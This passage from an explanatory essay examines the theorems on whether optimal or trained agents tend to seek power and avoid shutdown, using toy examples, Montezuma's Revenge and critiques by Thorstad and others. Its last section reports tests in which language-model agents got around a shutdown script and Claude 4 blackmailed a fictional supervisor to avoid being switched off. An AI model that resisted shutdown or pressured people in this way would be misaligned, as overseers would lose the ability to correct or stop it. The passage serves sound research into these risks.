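Now suppose a left press on the first step switches the machine off, and the lamp stays dark from then on. The chance that staying on is optimal depends on which outcomes can have different rewards under the machine's goal. In each row of the table, every distinguishable outcome has its own independent uniform reward, and the machine doesn't discount.

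| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after staying on | Outcomes after switching off | Chance that staying on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Last two colours | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| All ten colours | 512 | 1 | 512/513 |
| All ten presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The last row assumes that a log keeps recording presses after shutdown, when they have no effect. The machine and its lamp behave identically in all four rows. Recording more of the lamp's past makes staying on almost certain to be optimal, but recording presses that have no effect removes the tendency.

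A full record therefore doesn't remove the tendency to seek power if an action reduces what the agent can do later. In chess, for example, some positions allow many more legal moves than others. Beal and Smith studied chess programs that gave every position a random value. Programs that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far, because they tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more mobility, and more available moves gave them more random values to choose from. But if a log also recorded illegal moves that the board ignores, every position would allow equally many entries.

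Proposition 6.9 did not apply to the door because one choice settled in a single state at once, while the other passed through a hall first. Recording the lamp's colours also removes this mismatch. If the state is the list of colours so far, a dark lamp produces a new state on every step, just as a lit one does. The single path after shutdown then has the same shape as each of the 512 paths after staying on, so the proposition implies that staying on is favoured at every discount rate.

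The probability of 512/513 applies only to switching off on the first step. If the machine has a third button that switches it off at any step, there are 1,024 colour histories in which it stays on throughout and 1,023 in which it switches off at some point. Switching off immediately is best for one goal in 2,047, but switching off at some point is best for about half of all goals. In 512 of the 1,023 histories where the machine switches off, it does so only on the last step.

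### Rewards for what the agent observes

Turner later extended the theorems beyond MDPs in a setting much like the lamp with all its colours. For a finite number of steps, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations. Its utility function assigns a number to each complete sequence of observations, and this number need not be a sum of per-step rewards. The environment need not be Markov, and the agent need not see all of it.

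Each plan gives every observation history a probability, and the plan's value is each history's probability times its utility, summed over all histories. Value is calculated the same way from visit distributions. Turner concluded that the theorems were never specific to MDPs, since they compare sets of lists of weights by how likely each set is to contain the best list.

In his main example, the agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel on each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it flips the second pixel, it still has 49 choices among 10,000 pixels, which allow 10,000^49 = 10^196 observation histories, while death allows only one. We can swap the death history with each of the others in turn, so for every utility function, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 of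 its rearrangements make flipping the second pixel at least as good as flipping the first.

The same method covers a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping the first pixel leaves the agent with only two working pixels instead of killing it. The agent can then choose among 2^49 (about 5.6 × 10^14) histories. The histories available after flipping the second pixel contain more than 10^181 separate copies of that set.

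These figures rely on a stronger result than the 2021 guarantee of "at least half". Turner and Tadepalli prove that the guarantee grows with the number of copies. In the example with two rooms and an off switch, the agent can stay in any of three spots in the rooms, and each is a copy of the off state. At least three-quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function therefore make it average-optimal to avoid shutdown. The earlier figure of 24% for shutdown under uniform rewards is just below the 25% maximum this implies.

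Rewards attached to single states give a much weaker tendency toward survival than utilities over whole histories. Turner compares the two for a 2 × 2 image, whose states also show the time and whether the agent is alive. With average rewards, only the final image matters. The agent flips exactly one pixel on every step, so a living agent can reach only 8 of the 16 images on the last step, and at least 8/9 of rearrangements favour survival. Turner counts all 16 images, which would make the share at least 16/17. With utilities over observation histories, there are 4^49 histories (about 3 × 10^29) in which the agent stays alive and only one that follows death. Turner suggests that a random utility function over histories might therefore be far more dangerous in a highly capable agent than a random reward function over states.

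The extension still requires an agent that maximises expected utility and a finite set of options. It also requires copies, which always exist in a deterministic environment because each plan leads to one history and we can swap any two histories. Chance can remove them, as in the example with two sure states and two coin flips. A reader raised a similar case, in which one of two coloured lights appears at random after one choice and one of three after the other. Turner agreed that the theorems don't cover it, and added that a theorem covering every such case would prove too much.

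The power-seeking tendency disappears if utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A dead agent can still choose among 10,000 pixels on each step, with no effect, so 10^196 action sequences are available whether the agent dies or survives. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a random utility function of this kind would look like random twitching.

### Who chooses the states

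If the count can change this much, a critic may suspect that the answer depends on how the modeller chooses to define states. For example, if Pac-Man's "game over" screen were a million different states that look alike to us, most goals would favour walking into the ghost. Turner once accepted this objection but later answered it in a forum post.

Turner answers that a modeller can't choose the states freely once the agent and its task exist. Engineers decide what the agent receives as input, such as the pixels of the game screen, and which outputs the game accepts. The game's rules determine which screen follows each output. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and output, this already defines an MDP. Saying that "game over" is 5 googolplex states (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100) is therefore a claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false for Pac-Man. Turner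 accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

One commenter replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the inputs and outputs. Someone could build a Pac-Man agent that distinguishes only "killed by the ghost" from "still alive", and going towards the ghost would then close off much less. Designers want few states for simplicity and many for good performance, and no single encoding balances the two perfectly. Turner agreed that the encoding need not be unique. A forecaster can still combine the dynamics of the world with beliefs about which encoding engineers will use and what rewards they will give an agent with that encoding. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he didn't claim to have shown it.

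This is a good answer to the charge that the modeller can invent states at will. It also applies to Dreamland, where what the agent can tell apart determines whether a sheep-counting state is one state or ten. But it makes the conclusion depend on how the agent is engineered. Thorstad suggests that the success of some arguments for power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about a system's architecture, and Turner's position implies the same about his own theorems.

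An encoding limits which states a goal can distinguish, but a goal need not use every distinction the encoding allows. A camera may produce a million different pictures of a switched-off machine in slightly different light, and nobody would expect the machine's goal to value each picture separately. Turner noted this gap between the states an agent can tell apart and the features people use to write rewards, but he did not include it in his argument.

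### The chatbot and the action log

Another commenter made the tree argument using the example of a sales chatbot. Suppose the state is all the text written so far, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser. The chatbot can always add another message, whatever the customer does, so every state leads to equally many futures, and with independent, identically distributed rewards every state has equal POWER. Turner agreed, and said he saw no problem, because this chatbot has no convergent instrumental goals.

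The commenter answered that a capable enough chatbot, rewarded for the customer's payments, might manipulate the customer into helping it take over computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this describes what one reward function might favour, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. In the commenter's version, strings of text appear somewhere in the world regardless of what happens there, so the agent only fills one slot after another with text, and most goals over the resulting sequences give it no reason to favour one string over another. If people could switch off the computer that runs the chatbot, the tree would no longer be regular, and the usual argument would apply again.

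Both points are correct, and a small example shows how they are compatible. Suppose the chatbot chooses between two messages on each of ten steps, and its first message is either polite or insulting. An insulted customer leaves without buying anything, while a polite chatbot can sell any number of items from none to nine. Each opening leads to 512 possible complete texts. But if goals depend only on the number of items sold, a polite opening leaves ten possible outcomes, while an insult leaves only the outcome of no sales. If the rewards for the ten totals are drawn independently, the polite opening is strictly better in nine-tenths of cases and ties in the rest.

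The commenter then generalised the argument to any environment by adding a log of all the agent's actions, which affects nothing else. The enlarged environment is a regular tree with equal POWER everywhere, so the theorems don't imply a tendency to seek power there. The commenter thought it absurd that such a log could remove the case for instrumental convergence.

Turner's reply distinguishes changing the environment from changing the set of goals. Suppose that for most reward functions in some set over the original states, the optimal agent avoids shutdown. If we carry these functions over to the enlarged environment, they don't depend on the log, and each has the same optimal behaviour as before. The tendency disappears only if we replace the set with one in which every combination of world and log has its own independent reward. Adding the log doesn't affect any particular agent, but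 it changes what "most reward functions" refers to.

### Whether goals depend on the log

The choice of states can therefore build a result into the assumptions, but only when someone treats all rewards over those states as equally likely. Whether 512/513 or 1/2 is the better estimate for the machine with the lamp depends on what its goal is likely to be about.

Rohin Shah, another author of the 2021 paper, pointed out that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function over complete histories of actions. The function gives 1 to an action if the chosen policy would take it after that history, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches is optimal for such a function. To test how different state rewards are, Turner challenged the commenter to write a reward function over Pac-Man's screens for which a farsighted player begins by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist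 but seem hard to write, whereas with a log of actions we need only reward the desired moves.

Goals that depend partly on history are still common. People care whether someone earned money or stole it, even when the bank balance is the same. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if we allow these preferences, there is no goal that every agent is certain to pursue. But if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so he suspects such agents might still choose more powerful positions more often than not.

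The lamp allows a rough check on this conjecture. Suppose a goal is the sum of two parts. The first gives an independent uniform value to each of the 513 possible colour histories, and the second, which is multiplied by a weight *w*, does the same for each of the 1,024 lists of presses.

| Weight *w* on the presses | Share of goals for which switching off at once is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
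| 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 16% |
| Only the presses count | 50% |

A machine that is off can still choose the best of 512 lists of presses, but it has to accept whatever value its goal gives to a dark lamp. A machine that is on can look for a list that does well on both the lamp and the presses. The tendency to stay on weakens gradually as the presses matter more, and it remains even if they matter ten times as much as the lamp. It disappears only if the goal hardly depends on the lamp, or if each combination of lamp and presses has an unrelated value. This one example supports Tarsney's suspicion, but the result assumes that the goal adds the value of the lamp to the value of the presses.

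Rewards for actions can also come from training, as with the approval scores in MONA. Turner suggested that the tendency to seek power arises from goals about observations or states of the world, and that methods that judge actions directly might avoid it. But if an overseer approves actions for their long-run results, the score depends on the world again.

The commenter argues that the real world may already contain the log. If physical laws are deterministic and reversible, the exact position and motion of every atom determine everything that happened before. A complete description of the world then records every past action, provided that different actions have different physical effects. A security camera would also record past actions, on a smaller scale.

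Turner replied that a camera stops recording the agent's choices when the agent is destroyed, while the imagined log goes on recording them. This distinction matches the last two rows of the first table. A world that records only real events has one future after shutdown, or at least the machine can't choose among several. The record can hold any of 512 lists of presses only if something keeps choosing after shutdown. The commenter suggested such a case, in which a robot sealed in a box can't affect anything outside but its choices still leave traces inside. But a sealed robot that goes on choosing is in Dreamland, not switched off, and it has a reason to prefer the box only if its goal depends on which traces it leaves there. Turner also observed that making the world reversible doesn't remove the tendency for an agent that sees only part of it, because its observations then don't include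 the full record.

Turner and the commenter both expected the goals of real systems to have structure, and both considered weighting goals by simplicity. The commenter argued that few simple reward functions would depend on a log that makes up a tiny part of the world, so the log should hardly matter under this weighting. Turner wasn't convinced, because "press left every time" is also a simple goal. Neither calculated how much the log would matter under this weighting.

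In 2023, Turner added a note to his work on observation histories, calling it mathematically correct but practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe. He now thinks it treats reward functions as goals that an agent holds, whereas in practice rewards mostly serve to adjust a network during training, and the resulting policies are not optimal. He directs readers instead to a single post of his, which makes this argument about reward. He also mentions his work with Tadepalli as a follow-up that moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

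## Trained policies: Montezuma's Revenge and a choice about shutdown

Engineers run a training process and use whatever policy it produces, which may be far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore dropped the assumption of optimality. They treat any way of making decisions, including a whole training process, as a function that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. They then study how rearranging the parameter changes those probabilities.

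### Retargetability

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ brings about an outcome in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement φ reverses every choice in favour of A:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

In the simplified Pac-Man game, A contains only the ghost and B contains the two fruits. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit is a rearrangement of this kind, so there are two ways to retarget a player that picks the highest utility. In general, a procedure is retargetable *n* times over if there are *n* rearrangements such that:

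- each of them reverses every choice in favour of A;
- each turns a parameter into another one that the analyst considers possible;
- no two of them ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then shows that, for every parameter, at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. The proof matches each parameter that favours A with *n* that favour B, and the last condition prevents double counting. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements favour B, so at least two-thirds do for Pac-Man. The 2021 theorems cover the case *n* = 1 for optimal policies.

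This argument does not assume optimality, so very different procedures satisfy the condition. The table applies six of them to the six arrangements of the utilities 10, 5 and 0.

| Procedure | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks with probability proportional to e^utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
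| Picks at random among utilities of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last procedure fails. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the count holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as B contains *n* copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids the ghost just as often as one that tries to do well. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side and requires neither competence nor a sensible goal.

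An agent that "picks an outcome at random" is like someone who drives to a randomly chosen town, which takes skill. A player that presses random buttons may well run into the ghost, just as someone who turns the steering wheel at random would end up in a ditch.

### The first move in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are rare, which makes the game notoriously hard for learning algorithms. In their account, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. It starts on a platform, where up does nothing and down takes it down a ladder.

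The argument begins with the first action alone. Suppose each action has its own reward and the player takes the action with the highest reward. Let A contain only down and B contain the other four actions. Swapping the reward for down with each of the other four rewards gives four ways to retarget the player, so it chooses something other than down under at least four-fifths of the rearrangements of the rewards.

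A player that has to learn the rewards behaves similarly if it explores enough. Suppose its starting estimates are all low, and it makes *T* trials. On each trial it takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After each trial it replaces its estimate for that action with the reward it received, and at the end it settles on the action with the highest estimate. It finds the best action with probability of at least

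1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

because in the worst case it can reach that action only by exploring. Turner and Tadepalli use 100 trials and treat this probability as close to 1. It is at least 92% if ε = 0.1, but the formula guarantees only 22% if ε = 0.01.

With too little exploration, the learner may not be retargetable. Suppose the starting estimate for down is slightly higher than the others, all rewards are above these estimates, and the learner makes ten trials with ε = 0.01. In about 90% of runs it never explores, so it settles on down whatever the rewards are. Whether a training process is retargetable therefore depends on its settings.

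### Why four actions beat one

The player in this example faces a one-step bandit, in which no action leads to more POWER than another. Four actions beat one for the same reason that "any answer but Canberra" beat Canberra in the quiz, so the theorem doesn't help us predict which action the player will take.

The count for Pac-Man has the same form, since "anything but the cherry" also wins two to one. The two fruits form a meaningful group only because one move keeps both available and rules out the ghost. Pac-Man can turn right first and choose between the cherry and the apple later. In the bandit, every action ends the choice, so none rules out down while leaving the other four available.

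Counting actions can even give the opposite prediction from counting outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless its first action is down. Suppose, for illustration, that after going down it can choose among 99 final screens, and that every other action leads to the same death screen. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| What the goal rewards | Share of goals that favour going down |
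|---|---|
| The first action | 20% |
| The final screen | 99% |
| Both, added together | about 66% |

Most goals make the player die if rewards are assigned to actions, because four of its five actions are fatal, but nearly all goals make it survive if rewards are assigned to final screens. The game is the same in every row, so applying the theorem to a trained system requires knowing first whether training gives the system goals about its own actions or about their results.

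Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less concerning, but they also consider it less useful in practice. A cleaning company wants a robot that it can direct towards a clean kitchen or a clean hall, and has little use for one that it can only direct to turn left. By this reasoning, commercial demand favours the type of training that leads to the stronger tendency to survive.

### Leaving the first room

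The remaining cases concern where the player is after 1,000 steps. Suppose a goal assigns a separate reward to every screen the player could see at that point, and the player chooses the best. If the screens it can reach only by leaving the first room outnumber all other reachable screens *n* to one, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements make the player leave. Turner and Tadepalli don't estimate *n*, but argue that it is very large because scores, inventories and rooms combine in so many ways. Their count is also cautious, because screens that the player could reach both with and without leaving count on the side of staying.

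This case depends less on closing off options than the Pac-Man example does. A player that waits in the first room for 200 steps can usually still leave, so it loses access to few of the later screens. The result resembles the one about the robot that doesn't idle at a particular spot. Staying closes off options only when too few steps remain to get anywhere else.

Giving every screen its own reward is also unrealistic because, as Turner and Tadepalli observe, such a reward function would look like random noise to a person. They therefore consider rewards with only four numbers, one for each type of item the player holds at the end, such as 5 for each sword and 2 for each key. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other possibilities. Swapping the value of the key with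 each of the other three values gives *n* = 3, so at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour leaving. For the same game and player, this simpler reward function reduces the guarantee from an enormous ratio to three to one.

### What a learner has to discover

A real learning algorithm must find the items by exploring, rather than choose from a list of final screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that can explore the first three rooms to the right of the starting room, where it can get a sword. Each item has a different positive value. If the learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise it would have gone for the sword. If the designer swaps the two values, the learner leaves. The training process is therefore retargetable away from the first room.

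The paper also says this learner could finish with both a sword and a key. A learner that reliably got both would leave whenever both items had positive value, since together they are worth more than a key alone. The swap matters only for learners that don't find the best combination.

A moderate bias in the learner is enough to violate the definition. Suppose the way to the sword is hard to learn, so that a learner leaves only when the sword is worth at least three times as much as the key. With values of 10 and 1, it leaves when the sword has the higher value and stays when the key does. With values of 2 and 1, it stays either way, so swapping the values doesn't reverse its choice and the training process is not retargetable over all positive values. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the case where every item has the same value. Rearranging the values then changes nothing, and the learner's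 own bias decides whether it leaves.

DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, fails the condition completely. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published experiments, so it never got the first key. A reward for items can affect training only if the learner sometimes gets an item. DQN therefore gets zero reward and learns the same behaviour whatever the items are worth, so rearranging their values cannot make it leave the room.

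Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021, records how to return to places it has found and explores further from them. Turner and Tadepalli argue that it is more retargetable than DQN because it discovers more of the possible final inventories. They infer this from the algorithms' known results and did not train either one on rearranged rewards, so the contrast is plausible but untested.

They also speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for the starting position and nothing elsewhere, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the designer moves that reward to the end of the game, only a very capable algorithm learns to get there. In 2022 they explained in the same way why existing agents seemed harmless. They argued that optimal policies for most goals already favoured staying active, but that the agents of the time could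 not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to do so in the real world.

### POWER for an agent that knows only some of its options

An appendix to the 2021 paper already gives a way to describe such limits. Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows. POWER relative to pol is calculated as before, but for an agent that follows this policy. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

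A limited agent and a fully informed agent can choose different moves, as in the example with five terminal states from the first section. With uniform rewards, an agent with ordinary experience that picks the best state it knows how to reach goes left for two-thirds of reward functions, whereas a fully informed agent goes right for three-fifths. If the limited agent learns the two actions it is missing, its POWER on the right rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although the environment is the same. Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power by improving what it knows as well as by moving to a better state.

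They also note that when rewards are independent and identically distributed, an agent whose policy ignores the reward function has the same POWER in every state, equal to the average reward of a state. A learner like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, which behaves the same way whatever the items are worth, therefore has no more POWER in a part of the temple with more treasure. An agent must respond to its goal to have more POWER in one place than in another under such rewards, and most procedures that sometimes choose A must also respond to their goal to be retargetable.

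### Goals that fit the training data

Even a capable learner's goal isn't drawn at random from all possible reward functions, because its designers choose the rewards it is trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting argument still holds under this restriction. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, represented as a reward function, and define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

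This set can include goals that the designers didn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down for certain, and the others lead to further states. They make four assumptions about this setting:

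- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state that it visited in training.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The shutdown state pays its reward once, while other states pay on every visit.
- The discount rate is high enough for the agent to expect more than one discounted visit to at least one recurrent state, meaning a state to which some policy is certain to return.

Let V be the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state x under a policy that goes there and keeps returning. If x is *k* steps away and the agent can stay in it, V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. V is above 1 for any positive γ if x is one step away, but only for γ above about 0.82 if x is ten steps away, and above about 0.97 if it is a hundred steps away. A more farsighted agent therefore has more recurrent states that meet the condition V > 1.

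The proof swaps the reward of shutdown with the reward of x. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least V times the reward of x, and so higher than the reward of x. After the swap, x has the higher reward and the agent can collect it V times, so shutdown is no longer optimal. For example, suppose shutdown has a reward of 0.9, x has a reward of 0.05 and V = 10. The agent shuts down, because that gives 0.9 and going to x gives only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. After the swap, it can get 9 by going to x and only 0.05 by shutting down.

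Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped reward function still fits the training data. If *n* recurrent states meet the condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that shutdown gives a reward only once. Suppose the agent can either shut down or stay on in a single state forever, and both rewards are uniformly distributed. The theorem guarantees that at least half of goals favour staying on. At γ = 0.9 the actual share is 95%, because shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the other. If the off state gave its reward on every step, as in the 2021 theorems, the share would be exactly half. The result therefore comes more from the agent collecting reward for longer if it stays on than from the symmetry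 between goals.

The ban on negative rewards is equally important. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown, with a one-time reward of −1, and a state with a reward of −5 that it would visit ten times in discounted terms. It shuts down, because −1 is better than −50. If we swap the rewards, it still shuts down, because −5 is better than −10. In both cases the agent has a reason to stop, because continuing adds more negative reward.

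The claim that swapped goals still fit the training data also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list, at least if the goals count later rewards. If a farsighted robot walked past a closed door throughout training and never opened it, its behaviour rules out any goal that puts a large enough reward behind the door. A swap that moves such a reward there would therefore produce a goal that no longer fits the training data. This problem does not arise if the agent could not reach the new states from the states it visited in training.

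### How likely each compatible goal is

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. They call this a simplification and ask for work on how likely it is to hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the assumption is implausible. He adds that current systems learn general features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. In the same way, a model could carry over a habit of complying with shutdown requests to a new situation.

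Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown *w* times as likely as each of its *n* swapped versions. The guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + w). With nine recurrent states (*n* = 9), it is 90% if *w* = 1, 50% if *w* = 9 and about 8% if *w* = 100. The theorem gives *n* but not *w*, which depends on how a system generalises from its training.

Thorstad's objection defeats the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, but a system that learns general features may still learn the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent learned the general rule "go to the end of the level", which matched its training perfectly but wasn't the intended goal. A system trained almost entirely on finishing tasks might likewise learn "finish the task" and apply that rule when someone tries to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little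 experience with shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer, but he denies that the theorem supports this concern.

Researchers can also train against the incentive. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays the end of the game. Their reward scheme teaches an agent to collect as many coins as it can in a game of any given length, and to choose short and long games equally often. The agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures. In Thorstad's illustration, a game lasts two steps, and the button adds three more. An ordinary learner often presses the button because the extra time lets it collect a second coin, but an agent trained with the new scheme presses it only about half the time. This indifference to game length makes the agent safe to switch off, but Thorstad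 objects that it sacrifices performance, since the agent would still press the button only about half the time if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

### Turner's reservations

All these results assume that the trained agent pursues the reward function or a goal that stands in for it, an assumption Turner came to doubt. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument of his 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, that rewards affect how a network behaves in new situations but don't ensure that it will keep seeking reward there. DQN has a related limit, since its training responds only to rewards the agent receives, while an optimal policy also takes into account rewards in states the agent never visits.

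Turner also changed his mind about optimal policies. In an online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that thinking about them at all was misguided. Ngo suggested that the optimal design for human reproduction might be a brain that knows an enormous amount at birth, but that this doesn't help us predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note to the discussion accepting that Ngo had been right and calling his own failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for utility functions that an agent uses internally when it plans.

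This version of the claim applies only if a network plans towards some internal goal. The mathematics can't show that trained networks do this, so the claim also needs evidence about them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable agents will have such goals and that different rewards will produce different ones, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal.

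### Shutdown tests of language models

Tests of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 examine the choice about shutdown directly, but they meet only some of the theorems' conditions. In the most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to comply. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional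 supervisor who planned to switch it off. In the maths test, shutdown permanently ends the agent's options, while an agent that stays on has further decisions to make and a task that gives them value. The test doesn't address the claim about most goals, because every model had the same task and the same definition of success. To test that claim, researchers would have to train or instruct the same system with many different goals, including some that being switched off would serve, and count how often it resisted.
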